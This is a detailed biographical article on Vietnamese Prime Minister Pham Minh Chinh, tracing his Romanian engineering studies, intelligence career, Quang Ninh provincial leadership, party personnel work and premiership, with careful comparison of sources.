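# Pham Minh Chinh: from Romanian-trained engineer and security official to Prime Minister of Vietnam

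## Engineering studies in Romania and a career in state security, 1977–2011

Pham Minh Chinh was Prime Minister of Vietnam from 5 April 2021 to 7 April 2026, when Le Minh Hung succeeded him. He formally retired on 1 December 2026. Before becoming prime minister, he trained as a civil engineer in Bucharest, worked for 26 years in or for Vietnam's security service, ran the northern province of Quang Ninh and headed the Communist Party office that manages appointments. Vietnamese officials go by the last part of their names, as the CIA's *Leaders and Cabinet Members* (2025) notes, so he is called "Chinh" rather than "Pham".

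### Party and state in Vietnam

The Communist Party of Vietnam is the country's only legal party, and it chooses who will hold the top state posts before any state body votes. Every five years the party holds a National Congress, its largest gathering, where delegates elect a Central Committee of about 200 people. After the 13th Congress in early 2021, the committee had 180 full members, and the rest were alternates. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, the small group of senior leaders (19 after the 14th Congress in January 2026) that decides party and national policy.

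The National Assembly, the state's legislature, formally elects the prime minister, who heads the government and its ministries, but the party has already picked the candidate by then. The 13th Congress elected Chinh to the Central Committee on 30 January 2021, and the new committee put him in the Politburo the next day, according to VGP's *Politburo member, Head of the PCC Organization Commission Pham Minh Chinh*, an official biography on the government's news portal. In *Vietnam's New Cabinet* (2021), Carlyle Thayer, a longtime analyst of Vietnamese politics, dated the final decision on the cabinet to a Central Committee plenum (a full session) on 8–9 March. On 25 March, before the National Assembly voted on 5 April, Thayer was already answering questions about how good a prime minister Chinh would be.

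Thayer pointed out that Chinh's priorities were set before he took office, because the 13th Congress had already approved the development plans for the next five and ten years. Chinh's promotion depended on the members of the Central Committee, and Thayer judged that many of them supported him.

### Student in Bucharest

Chinh was born on 10 December 1958 and comes from Hoa Loc, a commune in Thanh Hoa province, south of Hanoi. His father was a local official and his mother a farmer. The Government of Viet Nam's detailed official biography has a single entry for his higher education, covering September 1977 to September 1984. It lists Hanoi University of Foreign Studies, where he did preparatory language study, and the civil engineering university in Bucharest, now the Technical University of Civil Engineering Bucharest (UTCB).

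He spent five years in the university's Faculty of Civil, Industrial and Agricultural Buildings and specialised in steel structures, according to Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Romanian university awards honorary doctorate to former PM Pham Minh Chinh* (2026). Five years of study ending in 1984 would have begun in 1979, so the first two years of the official entry were presumably spent on language study and other preparation. EU-CONEXUS, a university alliance to which UTCB belongs, confirms the faculty and lists him in the class of 1984 in *H.E. The Prime-Minister of Vietnam visits UTCB* (2024).

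It is less certain how good a student Chinh was. UTC, a transport university in Hanoi, reports that he graduated with honours, and *Gia tri cua tinh ban cua niem tin*, from VUFO, Vietnam's union of friendship organisations, calls him an excellent student. UTC and VUFO are both official Vietnamese bodies, and they were writing about their own prime minister's visit to his old university. His student record is a better source. The rector gave it to him during that visit, as Viet Nam News' *PM visits technical university, meets representatives of Romanian friendship organisations* (2024) reported with a photograph.

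From August 1982 until he graduated, Chinh was president of the Vietnamese Students' Association in Romania and secretary of the local committee of the Ho Chi Minh Communist Youth Union, the party's youth wing. He took on these roles at 23, and they are the first political posts in his official biography.

According to the official dates, Chinh began his studies in September 1977, counting his time in Hanoi, and joined the Communist Party on 25 December 1986. By that date he had been an intelligence officer for nearly two years. Some online biographies say instead that he went to Romania in 1976 and joined the party in 1982. The mistaken 1982 date may come from his Youth Union post, which he took up in August of that year.

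### Why Romania

Vietnam and Romania established diplomatic relations in 1950, and both had communist governments until the end of 1989. Aid between communist states included training. VGP's *Gov’t chief visits Technical University of Civil Engineering of Bucharest in Hungary* (2024) reports that Chinh, returning to the university in January 2024, recalled Romania's help during Vietnam's "national liberation" and its later development (the headline mistakenly places the university in Hungary instead of Romania). Speeches at friendship events like this one offer little evidence of how Hanoi chose the subjects or the students. But Vietnam had an obvious use for structural engineers after decades of war ended in 1975, and that is probably a large part of the explanation.

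Romania appears to have trained a large number of Vietnamese students. UTCB alone trained about 1,000 between 1970 and 1980, according to Báo ảnh Việt Nam, and Le Minh Hung has spoken of thousands across Romania. The headline of Romanian Business Journal's *PM of Vietnam, Pham Minh Chinh, visits Romania* (2024) gives a total of only 400 Vietnamese experts. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the smaller one covers a narrower group, such as postgraduate specialists. The numbers later fell, and UTCB has enrolled only five Vietnamese students since 2008. Romania has now raised its scholarship quota for Vietnam from 20 a year to 100.

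### Academic titles

Chinh defended a doctoral thesis in law in 2000 and received the title of associate professor in March 2010. His short official biography gives the title as associate professor "of Law", while the detailed one gives it as "of Security Science". In Vietnam, a state council confers the title, and people outside university teaching can hold it, though the short biography does list "university lecturer" among Chinh's roles in 2006.

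The public record supports Chinh's doctoral title but contains very little about the scholarship behind it. Neither biography names the thesis or the institution that awarded the doctorate. In 2000 he was a senior manager in an intelligence department, which he had joined the year before, and was also taking a political theory course at the party's senior school that ran from September 1999 to September 2001. Vietnamese officials often study while they work, so this workload is not evidence against the degree.

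UTCB awarded Chinh his second doctorate, an honorary one, at the government headquarters in Hanoi on 30 November 2026, the day before he formally retired. The headline of VietNamNet's *Former Vietnamese PM Pham Minh Chinh receives honorary doctorate in Romania* (2026) gives the wrong country, but its text gives the right one. The vice-rector, Stoian Mirela Mădălina, presented the doctorate in front of Le Minh Hung and other current and former leaders, and cited Chinh's contribution to Vietnam and to relations between the two countries. According to VnExpress' *Nguyên Thủ tướng Phạm Minh Chính nhận danh hiệu tiến sĩ* (2026), Chinh replied that knowledge has meaning only when people use it for their country and its people, and that higher office calls for more humility and more learning. He also said he had always regarded Romania as his second homeland.

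### The ministry he joined

Chinh graduated in September 1984, waited four months for the state to assign him a job, and in January 1985 became an intelligence officer in what is now the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry runs the police and internal security and has its own intelligence service. From 1975 to 1998 it was called Bộ Nội vụ, translated as either Ministry of Interior or Ministry of Home Affairs. The present Ministry of Home Affairs is a different body, which deals with civil servants and local government. The Wilson Center's description of *Top Secret Vietnamese Ministry of Interior Transcript of Speech* calls the ministry Chinh joined Vietnam's equivalent of the Soviet KGB. Its powers had grown after the Politburo, which saw a rising threat to the regime, passed a resolution in December 1980 to strengthen its public security and police forces. The UMD Digital Archive's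 *Vietnam. Interior Ministry* lists the resolution among its holdings.

The Ministry of Public Security's *History of People's Public Security Forces of Vietnam* (2025) shows how the ministry sees its work. After 1975, its forces hunted agents sent into the country by hostile states and exile groups. After communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe, the stated danger became "peaceful evolution", the party's term for foreign efforts to bring down its rule without war. The book praises the ministry and treats dissidents as enemies, so it is more useful as evidence of the outlook of the institution in which Chinh made his career than as history.

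The intelligence force traces its origin to a February 1946 decree that gave the new public security department the task of gathering intelligence. According to CAND's *Public security intelligence force marks 75th founding anniversary*, Nguyen Xuan Phuc, Chinh's predecessor as prime minister, said at the anniversary that the force answers first to the party, which has "absolute and direct leadership", and then to the state president, the prime minister and the minister.

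### From intelligence officer to deputy minister

The following posts and dates come from the detailed biography. Chinh's first post was in the Department of Intelligence, then part of the ministry's General Department of Security (a large division made up of several departments). He took a three-month course in external affairs at the foreign ministry's institute in 1985 and spent most of a year at the School of Intelligence from September 1986. In August 1987 he moved to the intelligence unit for the southern region. From January 1989 the unit is listed under a General Department of Intelligence instead of the General Department of Security, so the intelligence service had apparently become a separate division. A year later he transferred to the Department of Europe and America within the General Department of Intelligence.

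From March 1991 to November 1994 Chinh served at the Vietnamese embassy in Bucharest as third secretary and then second secretary, both junior diplomatic ranks. Officially, he was an officer of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Romania's communist government had fallen in December 1989, so he came back to a country that had just gone through what the security ministry was trying to prevent in Vietnam. He then returned to intelligence, becoming deputy head of a division in the Department of Europe, and also worked in the secretariat that served the ministry's leaders. The secretariat job may have helped his later rise, since it put him close to the people who decided promotions, though no source connects the two.

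Chinh's first recorded post involving technology began in May 1999, when he became deputy director of the department for economic, scientific, technological and environmental intelligence. He later became its acting director and then its director. In May 2006 he became deputy head of the General Department of Intelligence, still in charge of the same field. He worked in that field for more than ten years, longer than in any other during his security career. The ministry promoted him to major general in April 2007.

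The department's work has to be inferred from its name and its place in the ministry. As of 2018, the ministry's intelligence bureaus included one for economic, scientific and technical intelligence, while a separate bureau handled economic security. This suggests that Chinh's department collected information about foreign economies and technology and left the protection of Vietnam's own to others. The inference is tentative because the 2018 structure dates from after his time there.

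Chinh took charge of the General Department of Logistics-Engineering in December 2009 and became its full director in February 2010. The Vietnamese term in its title, *kỹ thuật*, can mean engineering or technology in general, so the name alone does not show that he had returned to engineering. The ministry's 2018 structure, which had bureaus for equipment, for buildings and barracks, and for information technology and ciphers, again gives some indication of the department's work. The general department no longer exists. In August 2018 the ministry removed six general departments, the tier at which Chinh had served, as Viet Nam News' *Ministry of Public Security undergoes reshuffle* (2018) reported.

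He became a lieutenant general in July 2010 and deputy minister of public security in August. His portfolio covered logistics and engineering, finance, science, technology and the environment, but not criminal investigation or political policing. In January 2011 the party's 11th Congress elected him to the Central Committee, and that August he left the ministry for Quang Ninh.

### Three official versions

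This account draws on one of at least three biographies that the Vietnamese state has issued. The short version from VGP ends with his election to the Politburo on 31 January 2021 and still describes him as head of the party's personnel office, so it dates from the two months before he became prime minister. The same portal had published the detailed version, *Biography of Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh* (2021), by the day he was elected prime minister. A third, from the Embassy of Vietnam in Canada, gives the same dates as the detailed version but words several posts differently.

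| Years | Short version | Detailed version | Embassy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | "Scientific researcher", Ministry of Home Affairs, from 1984 | Intelligence officer from January 1985 | Officer, General Department of Security |
| 1987–1991 | First secretary, embassy in Romania, from 1989 | Intelligence officer: southern region, then Europe and America | Officer, General Department of Security |
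| 1991–1994 | No new entry | Third, then second secretary, embassy in Romania | Same as detailed version |
| 1994–1999 | Ministry of Public Security from 1996 | Intelligence officer, Department of Europe; leaders' secretariat | Officer, leaders' secretariat |
| 1999–2006 | Law doctorate (2000); no post listed | Deputy director to director of one intelligence department | Deputy head to head of the whole General Department of Intelligence |
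| 2006–2009 | Deputy head of an unnamed general department; expert at the Government Office | Deputy head, General Department of Intelligence | Deputy director for economic and technological intelligence |

The short version of Chinh's biography makes him look like a researcher and diplomat who moved into public security in middle age. Thayer's March 2021 analysis follows this version, listing twelve years of "various posts", beginning with research at the Ministry of Home Affairs and diplomacy in Romania, and then public security from 1996. Eleven days later, the government published an account of his intelligence career in English.

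The "Ministry of Home Affairs" of 1984 was the security ministry under its old name, so even the short version puts Chinh there from the start. This resolves part of the conflict. The entry for 1996 is misleading, since he did not change ministries that year and the ministry did not take its present name until 1998. "Scientific researcher" could be a cover title or a fair description of an analyst with an engineering degree.

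The embassy dates cannot both be right. If Chinh arrived in 1989, he might have watched the Romanian revolution from inside the embassy, but according to the detailed dates, he was in southern Vietnam at the time.

The detailed version is the most credible of the three. It gives months as well as years, it lists a lower diplomatic rank than the short version does, and the government kept it on the prime minister's own website. The embassy version appears to contain a translator's error. It lists Chinh as head of the entire intelligence service by 2006 and then as deputy head. No other source records this demotion, and it fits badly with his promotion to general the next year.

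But all three come from the same state, and no independent account of his work in those years is available to check them against. The detailed version includes units and ranks but no information about what operations he took part in, whom he recruited or watched, or what he achieved. The list of his honours includes a Military Exploit Order and two Feat Orders, with no dates or reasons. It is also unclear whether he kept working for the intelligence service while the foreign ministry employed him in Bucharest. His posts covering Europe immediately before and after suggest that he did, but the foreign ministry may simply have borrowed him because he spoke Romanian.

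## Running Quang Ninh province and the party's personnel office, 2011–2021

Chinh had never run a province when he left the security ministry to become party secretary of Quang Ninh in August 2011. The province, on the coast east of Hanoi, borders China. It is Vietnam's main coal producer and has a world heritage site, Ha Long Bay. According to the Government of Vietnam's detailed biography, he left in February 2015 to become deputy head of the Central Organization Commission, the party office that manages appointments. *Vietnam's Frontrunner for Prime Minister* (Fulcrum, 2021), by Hai Hong Nguyen, a researcher at the University of Queensland, dates the move to April.

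### What a provincial party secretary can decide

Vietnamese provinces have wide powers over business. They issue licences, allocate land, oversee inspections and interpret national rules, as Edmund Malesky, a political economist at Duke University, explained in a 2026 article for Singapore Management University. A chairman runs the provincial government, called the People's Committee. The party secretary ranks above the chairman and leads the provincial party committee, whose resolutions set the government's priorities. Chinh also headed the party committee of the province's military.

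Investors watch how well a province's secretary and chairman get on. An executive of AMATA, a Thai developer active in Quang Ninh since 2013, praised the province because the two went to the same meetings and gave the same message. Vietnam Investment Review's *Quang Ninh retains mantle in latest PCI evaluation* quotes the executive calling this "very rare".

A provincial party secretary still depends on Hanoi for laws, permission and much of the province's money. Quang Ninh collected VND21.9 trillion (about $1 billion) in 2010, but 70% of it came from taxes on trade, which went to the central government, according to VietNamNet. The province also had to ask the government before it could hire foreign consultants or try public-private partnerships.

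### The reforms

Most of the detail about Chinh's time in Quang Ninh comes from people who worked under him. VietNamNet's account, published after he became prime minister, relies on Nguyen Xuan Ky, who ran the party committee's office under Chinh and later became secretary himself, and on Nguyen Van Thanh, a former vice chairman of the province.

Thanh tells how the province tried to get an American billionaire to build a casino resort on Van Don, an island district. The trip from Hanoi took nearly a day by road, so officials borrowed a steel tycoon's aircraft. The billionaire asked Chinh about transport links, the national plan for Van Don, which law would protect an investment of tens of billions of dollars, and who could take decisions on the prime minister's behalf. The province had no good answers, and the billionaire left. As provincial secretary, Chinh could act on the first two questions,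 but the other two needed national legislation.

The slogan of his term was "from brown to green", meaning from coal to tourism and services. VietNamNet traces the policy to the 2000s, with a stronger push from 2010, the year before he arrived. Chinh's contribution was to sign a party resolution on tourism in May 2013 and to try to win over retired party leaders who had risen through the coal industry and asked why the province needed to change. The province planned to keep mining but to shift from open pits to underground mines, control dust and stop moving coal by road and ferry. In the city of Cam Pha, mining occupied a third of the land.

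In 2012 the province began work on seven strategic plans with the American consultancies McKinsey and BCG and the Japanese firms Nikken Sekkei and Nippon Koei. It finished them in 2014. Quang Ninh was the first province to ask permission to use foreign consultants for this work, according to VietNamNet, and the consultants also suggested private finance for infrastructure. In December 2013 the party committee told officials to test three arrangements:

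- public leadership with private management;
- public investment with private management;
- private investment for public use.

The projects that followed included expressways, the Bach Dang bridge, a cruise port and Van Don airport. Ky estimates that each dong of state money spent on infrastructure brought in eight or nine dong from elsewhere. That ratio leaves out whatever the province gave investors in return, so it is a poor measure of whether the deals were good value.

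Chinh's successors did most of the building. The province once had to cancel the airport's groundbreaking ceremony after sending the invitations because a senior official asked where the money would come from. In Ngo's *Quang Ninh* (2016), an interview published almost a year after Chinh left, his successor Nguyen Van Doc listed the airport and the Ha Long–Van Don highway among projects that had only just started.

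Administrative reform moved faster. According to the state radio broadcaster VOV, Quang Ninh in 2012 became the first province to pilot public administrative centres, where people and firms can deal with several offices in one place. By early 2016, Doc said, the province was issuing investment certificates in 7–10 days instead of 25, and construction permission took 109 days instead of 237. The Chinese textile group Texhong got the certificate for its $300 million yarn factory within 24 hours of completing the paperwork.

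### What firms thought

The best outside check on these reforms is the Provincial Competitiveness Index (PCI), a yearly score of how well each province is governed for business. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) produces it, and the US government's aid agency supported it for most of its history.

The researchers start with a random sample of private firms in every province. Malesky (2014), in *The Vietnam Provincial Competitiveness Index 2013*, used answers from 8,093 domestic firms. The answers, together with some official data, go into ten sub-indices:

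- the cost of starting a business;
- access to land and security of premises;
- transparency;
- informal charges, which usually means bribes;
- time lost to procedures and inspections;
- bias towards state, foreign or well-connected firms;
- how actively provincial leaders solve firms' problems;
- business support services;
- labour training;
- the settlement of legal disputes.

The researchers regress private firms' performance on each PCI sub-index and give more weight to the parts of governance most closely tied to business results. In 2013 these were transparency, labour training and business support. A separate index covers roads and ports, so Chinh's best-known projects do not enter the PCI directly.

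Quang Ninh was already a reasonably well-run province when he arrived, having ranked 7th of 63 in the 2010 Provincial Competitiveness Index (PCI), its best result up to then. It ranked 20th in 2012, his first full year, and rose to 4th in 2013, as Vietnam Business Forum's *PCI 2013* (2014) reported. The improvement therefore looks much larger when measured from 2012 than from 2010.

VCCI also changed the index in 2013, the year of the jump, adding the sub-index on bias and recalculating the weights. Malesky found a correlation of 0.72 between the 2012 and 2013 rankings, about the same as in earlier years, so the new method probably does not explain the jump. But other places moved as far that year. Hanoi rose 18 places, and Quang Ngai, which had never ranked above 18th, came 7th.

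The later ranks are better evidence because they lasted. Quang Ninh came 5th in 2014, 3rd in 2015 and 2nd in 2016, according to VietnamPlus' *Quang Ninh's efforts pay off in improving competitiveness*. It then came first every year from 2017 to 2023, according to Vy Anh and Minh Hue's *Quang Ninh ranks first in provincial competitiveness index for 7th straight year* (2024). Hai Phong, the neighbouring port city, overtook it in 2024.

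Residents seem to have seen less improvement than firms did. PAPI, an index that surveys citizens about local government, ranked Quang Ninh 62nd in 2016, the same year the province came second in the PCI. It had risen to third in PAPI by 2019, according to VietnamPlus' *Quang Ninh maintains GRDP growth of over 10 percent*, but that recovery came after Chinh had left.

### Growth before, during and after

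The province's economy grew more slowly in the five-year period that covers Chinh's term than in the periods before and after it.

| Period | Chinh's position | Average growth a year | PCI rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Security ministry | 12.7% | 7th in 2010 |
| 2011–2015 | Provincial secretary, August 2011 to February 2015 | 9.2% | 20th in 2012, 4th in 2013, 5th in 2014, 3rd in 2015 |
| 2016–2020 | Head of the Central Organization Commission | 10.7% | 2nd in 2016, then 1st |
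| 2021–2023 | Prime minister from April 2021 | Above 10% every year | 1st |

The first growth figure comes from Vietnam Business Forum's *Developing towards Green Economic Model*, the second from Doc and the third from VietnamPlus. Lý (2023), in *Quang Ninh's 2023 GRDP growth estimated at 11.02%*, reported that 2023 would be the eighth straight year of double-digit growth, which means the run began in 2016.

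The slowdown is probably a little worse than the table suggests. According to VietnamPlus' *Ideal conditions for Quang Ninh's development*, growth was still above 12% in 2011, when Chinh was in charge for less than five months. If the figures are comparable, growth averaged about 8.5% over the next four years. The master plan the Government of Vietnam (2013) approved for the province set targets of 9.5–10.5% a year up to 2015 and 14–15% after that. Quang Ninh missed both targets, the second by a wide margin.

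This is weak evidence against Chinh, since the whole country was struggling. Only 6.4% of the firms in Malesky's 2012 and 2013 surveys had increased their investment, compared with 27.6% in 2006. Quang Ninh still grew about one and a half times as fast as the country from 2011 to 2015, down from almost twice as fast in the previous five years. Doc also reported that the poverty rate fell from 7.68% to 1.55% from 2011 to 2015.

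The argument for crediting Chinh is that plans and simpler procedures take years to affect output, and growth did pick up from 2016. Ngoc Anh (2026) reports that provinces' PCI scores in 2022 correlated with their business results in 2025, which the index's researchers read as a lag of about three years. This seems to support the argument, but well-governed provinces tend to stay well governed, so the correlation could appear without any lag. Doc had been Chinh's chairman and Ky his office chief, so there was continuity after Chinh left, but at least three leaders share the credit for what followed.

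Ky divides the credit in a way that favours the prime minister. Ky admits that Quang Ninh attracted only a few hundred million dollars of foreign investment over five years while Hai Phong attracted tens of billions, and that Covid exposed how much Quang Ninh had come to depend on tourism. But Ky says that Chinh had always planned for manufacturing and that the province later neglected it. Quang Ninh has since moved towards industry, which drove much of its 11.9% growth in 2025, the fastest in the country, according to VCCI (2026).

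A few days before the 13th Congress opened in January 2021, major state newspapers ran a series of articles on Quang Ninh's success and Chinh's part in it. Hai Hong Nguyen thought the papers had apparently received instructions to run them to clear the way for Chinh's promotion. The campaign could not have affected the province's PCI ranks, which were already public, but it could affect who got the credit for them.

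Chinh looks like an effective provincial secretary who took over a strong province, improved its dealings with business and left usable plans. The growth figures barely affect that judgement.

### The special economic zones

The billionaire's questions about law and authority arose again in 2018, when the government tried to create three special zones with their own rules: Van Don in Quang Ninh, Northern Van Phong in Khanh Hoa and Phu Quoc in Kien Giang. The draft law would have allowed leases of up to 99 years. Many Vietnamese feared that China would use the zones to gain a foothold in the country, and protests, some of them violent, broke out in Ho Chi Minh City and elsewhere. The National Assembly suspended the bill, and the government later withdrew it.

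Some of Chinh's involvement in the plans for special economic zones is well documented. In 2013 he hosted a delegation from Shenzhen, the Chinese city that grew from such a zone. By March 2014 Quang Ninh had submitted its own scheme for a special zone at Van Don. In January 2018 Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc set up and headed a national steering committee on the zones, with Chinh as one of three deputy heads (Tung Anh, 2018, *PM Phuc serves as Head of the National Steering Committee for SEZ establishment*). The other two were a deputy prime minister and a vice chairman of the National Assembly. That year Chinh also led a group of Quang Ninh officials to Shenzhen, three years after leaving the province.

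It is less clear whether Chinh was the driving force behind the law. Le Dang Doanh, a retired economic adviser to five prime ministers, told Pham and Murray (2021), in *Vietnam's new PM a surprise, but won't herald change in approach to US, China*, that it was "obviously" Chinh who promoted the bill and lobbied for it. Pham Quang Minh, a former university dean in Hanoi, told them only that Chinh had "possibly" promoted it because of his experience in Quang Ninh. Hai Hong Nguyen called it a rumour that Chinh was behind the Van Don zone and the draft law.

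Doanh is a well-placed witness, and the record from 2013 onwards makes it likely that Chinh supported the zones strongly. His seat on the committee does not prove this, because he had a reason to be there whatever he thought of the policy. The zones needed new administrative structures, and the office he headed by then advises on the structure of party and state bodies. The minister of home affairs was a permanent member, presumably for a similar reason.

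There is much less evidence that Chinh favoured China. Hai Hong Nguyen wrote that he "seems to have offered special treatment" to Chinese investors in Quang Ninh, and Texhong's 24-hour certificate fits that description. But in the same years he was also courting an American casino investor and paying American and Japanese consultants.

He was still pursuing the policy as prime minister. In March 2026, three weeks before he left office, he asked ministries to refine a proposal for special zones that included Van Don, Van Phong and Phu Quoc, according to VOV's *PM calls for breakthrough policies for special economic zones in Vietnam*.

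### How the personnel office works

Chinh spent a year as deputy head of the Central Organization Commission. He joined the Politburo in January 2016 and became head of the Commission the next month. He also joined the Secretariat, which runs the party's daily business.

The Commission is formally an advisory body. According to VGP's *Politburo appoints new Chairman of Central Organization Commission* (2026), it assists the Politburo and the Secretariat with appointments, the structure of party and state offices, and "internal political protection", which means checking party members' histories and loyalty. Hai Hong Nguyen described it more bluntly as the body that "decides who is in or out". Both descriptions make sense because the Politburo takes the final decision on senior posts, but the Commission prepares that decision, and leaders are too busy to examine every candidate themselves.

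The Commission also helps write the party's personnel rules. In December 2017 the Politburo issued a regulation that the Commission had proposed, the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Quy định về phân cấp quản lý cán bộ và bổ nhiệm* (2017). It divides authority over officials between the levels of the party and covers both appointments and the nomination of candidates for elected posts. Its definition of managing officials begins with selecting them and placing them in jobs. Senior officials go where the party sends them, often to a province and back. Chinh's own moves from the security ministry to Quang Ninh and then to the Commission followed that pattern.

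The PCI is now a regular part of selecting provincial leaders, according to the Duke Center for International Development. Malesky has noted that provincial leaders objected most to low ranks in the years before party congresses, when they were hoping for promotion. Chinh therefore had a career interest in Quang Ninh's rank while he ran the province, and he then took charge of the office that advises on such promotions.

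### His record there

The party tightened its control of appointments while Chinh ran the Commission. In May 2018 the Central Committee passed a resolution on the quality of officials, especially the most senior ones. The party later cited it in a regulation that made personnel work subject to inspection. Party rules also bar close relatives from holding certain linked posts, such as party secretary and head of the organization office in the same province. The Politburo and the Central Committee issued these rules collectively, so it is hard to say how much of their content was Chinh's.

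The same goes for the cuts to party and state offices. The Central Committee ordered a broad programme of mergers and staff cuts in October 2017, and the police ministry lost its six general departments the following year. Chinh's office was responsible for advising on structure, and he had some experience of the subject, since Quang Ninh had named streamlining its staff as a priority for 2014.

His largest task was preparing personnel for the 13th Congress. Party congresses take place at every level, from local branches up to the National Congress, and each elects a new leadership from candidates whom party bodies have already screened. In its report to the congress, the Communist Party of Vietnam judged its own preparations to be very active, in line with the rules and of good quality.

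Chinh also sat on the Central Steering Committee for Anti-corruption, which party leader Nguyen Phu Trong chaired. According to ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, the committee brought together several bodies. The party's internal affairs commission advised it, its inspection commission investigated and punished party members, and the Ministry of Public Security enforced the law. A personnel chief was an obvious member, because someone had to propose replacements for officials who lost their posts through investigations. The seat seems to come with the job. The People's Army Newspaper reports that on taking over the Commission in April 2026, Nguyen Duy Ngoc also became deputy head of the anti-corruption committee and head of the sub-committee on internal political protection, which Chinh had once led.

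Running the Commission gave Chinh an advantage that ministers did not have. Many members of the Central Committee, which settles nominations for the top state posts, owed their recent promotions partly to his office. Pham Quang Minh guessed that at least half of the members "had reason to be grateful to him". Nobody outside the party can check how they voted, and a personnel chief also disappoints the people who miss out on promotion. According to Hai Hong Nguyen, Chinh was the first head of the Commission to become prime minister since Vietnam's economic reforms began in 1986. His successor as prime minister, Le Minh Hung, came straight from the same job.

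## Prime Minister, 2021–2026: election, record and departure

The party had in effect picked Chinh as prime minister before the 13th Congress opened. The outgoing Central Committee met on 16–17 January 2021 to settle the top posts. The next day, Le Hong Hiep (2021), an analyst at ISEAS, cited "informal but credible information" and correctly reported that Nguyen Phu Trong would stay as party leader, Nguyen Xuan Phuc would move from prime minister to state president, Chinh would replace Phuc, and Vuong Dinh Hue would chair the National Assembly.

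### Two elections in four months

The formal nomination came in March, when Trong told the new Central Committee that the Politburo wanted it to decide on the candidates for president, prime minister and Assembly chair, according to the state news agency VNA's *13th PCC's second plenum considers candidates for leading positions*. Chinh, still head of the Central Organization Commission, presented the Politburo's reply to members' comments on the nominations, which almost certainly included his own. VNA's *Party Central Committee adopts resolution of second plenum* reported that the committee then voted on candidates for both the Assembly's current term and the next one. The party had therefore settled who would hold these posts in the next term more than two months before the public elected the deputies who would vote on them.

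Under the constitution (English text in Constitute Project's *Viet Nam 1992 (rev. 2013)*, 2013), the state president proposes a prime minister and the Assembly elects one from among its members. On 5 April deputies voted by secret ballot and then adopted a resolution on the result. The published count is from the vote on the resolution, not the secret ballot.

| Vote | In favour | Present | All deputies | Share of those present | Share of all deputies |
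|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2021 | 462 | 466 | 480 | 99.1% | 96.25% |
| 26 July 2021 | 479 | 479 | 499 | 100% | 95.99% |

The vote counts and the shares of all deputies come from two Việt Nam News articles, *Phạm Minh Chính elected Prime Minister of Việt Nam* (2021) and *Phạm Minh Chính confirmed as PM* (2021). Dividing the counts by the shares gives the totals of 480 and 499 deputies. VNA reports on the national election website match both counts, but this is weak confirmation because Việt Nam News belongs to VNA. Hoang (2021), in *New parliament re-elects PM Pham Minh Chinh*, mistook the July figure for a share of the votes cast. Nobody present voted against the July resolution, and the remaining 4% of deputies were absent.

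The Assembly elected Chinh twice in 2021 because a government's term is tied to the Assembly's. In April the outgoing Assembly could elect him only for the rest of the 2016–2021 term. Voters chose a new Assembly on 23 May, and it had to elect a prime minister for 2021–2026. The constitution required only the July vote. It lets an existing government stay on until a new Assembly forms the next, so Phuc could have remained prime minister until July, but the party presumably wanted its new leaders in their state posts soon after the congress. In 2026 the new Assembly was already sitting in April, so Chinh's successor needed only one vote.

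### Surprise and forecasts

Chinh was the first prime minister since 1986 who had not been a deputy prime minister in the previous term, and he had never held a senior economic post in central government. Hue, an economist and former deputy prime minister, looked like the more conventional choice. Even so, Le Hong Hiep found Chinh's promotion less surprising than Trong's third term, which broke a limit in the party's constitution. The party also exempted Phuc from its age limit of 65 and left the south without any of the top four posts. Le Hong Hiep thought these exceptions came from bargaining between factions, which is plausible, though the bargaining was secret.

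Four analysts wrote about what to expect from him:

- Thayer thought Chinh would have to rely on his deputy prime ministers for expertise in administration and economic policy, and left open whether he would be effective.
- Hai Hong Nguyen, writing for Fulcrum, thought Vietnam could reach its goal of $5,000 in GDP per head by 2025 if nothing else went badly wrong. He cited an IMF forecast of almost 7% average growth.
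- Le Hong Hiep suggested in Fulcrum's *Work Cut Out for Vietnam's New Prime Minister* that Chinh's lack of national economic experience might push him towards bolder reforms, to answer the doubters.
- Strangio (2021), in *Vietnam Confirms Appointment of Security Official as Next Prime Minister*, expected no significant break in Vietnam's political direction and a continued hard line on corruption and dissent.

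Hai Hong Nguyen also wrote that Chinh's only experience with Western countries was a short visit to Finland and Britain in 2018. Chinh's intelligence posts covering Europe and America were not yet public at the time.

### The 2021 Covid wave

Vietnam had recorded fewer than 3,000 Covid cases and 35 deaths in the first 15 months of the pandemic. The Delta variant began spreading about three weeks after Chinh took office. Deaths rose from 18 in May to 11,487 in August, according to *COVID-19 in Vietnam and Its Impact on Road Trauma*, and the government locked down about 32 million people, a third of the population, from 23 July to 31 October. *A Community-Based Model of Care During the Fourth Wave* describes how Ho Chi Minh City built hundreds of community centres and temporary hospitals but still ran out of room.

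Chinh became head of the national steering committee on Covid on 24 August, replacing Deputy Prime Minister Vu Duc Dam, who had led it since January 2020. VGP's *PM becomes head of National Steering Committee for COVID-19 Response* (2021) reports that the country's top leaders, including Trong, made the decision at a meeting. Trong explained the change by saying that the outbreak would probably last a long time, especially in the south, according to VnExpress' *Prime Minister Chinh to lead national Covid-19 prevention committee*. The next day Chinh signed the decision reorganising the committee, with three deputy prime ministers and a vice chairman of the Assembly as his deputies. To Lam, then minister of public security, was one of its ten members, according to VGP's *Changes to National Steering Committee for COVID-19 Response* (2021). Party secretaries took direct charge in the provinces.

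Deaths fell to 8,237 in September. The new committee deserves little credit for this, because people usually die weeks after infection and the lockdown had already lasted a month when Chinh took over. The decision in October to stop trying to eliminate the virus was more clearly his government's own. The government adopted the new policy of "safety, flexibility, and effective control" by its own resolution, at the health minister's request, though the Politburo must at least have accepted such a large change.

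Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Ho Chi Minh City adapted its care pathway* that by the end of September 2022 Vietnam had recorded 43,057 COVID-19 deaths and 10.3 million cases, 99.9% of them in the wave that began in April 2021. Deaths were about 0.4% of confirmed cases. In September 2021 the proportion was 2.5%, above a world average of 2.06% given in *Knowledge, attitude, and perception regarding COVID-19-related prevention practice among residents in Vietnam*. Vaccines and milder variants probably account for most of the difference. Chinh took over a largely unvaccinated country whose earlier success depended on keeping the virus out, and his government was slow to find an alternative once that failed.

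### Growth against the targets

On the day Chinh took over the Covid committee, the World Bank published *Vietnam's economy is forecast to grow by about 4.8 percent in 2021* (2021). The economy grew that year at little more than half the forecast rate.

| Year | Target | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6% | 2.58% |
| 2022 | 6–6.5% | 8.02%, later revised to 8.12% |
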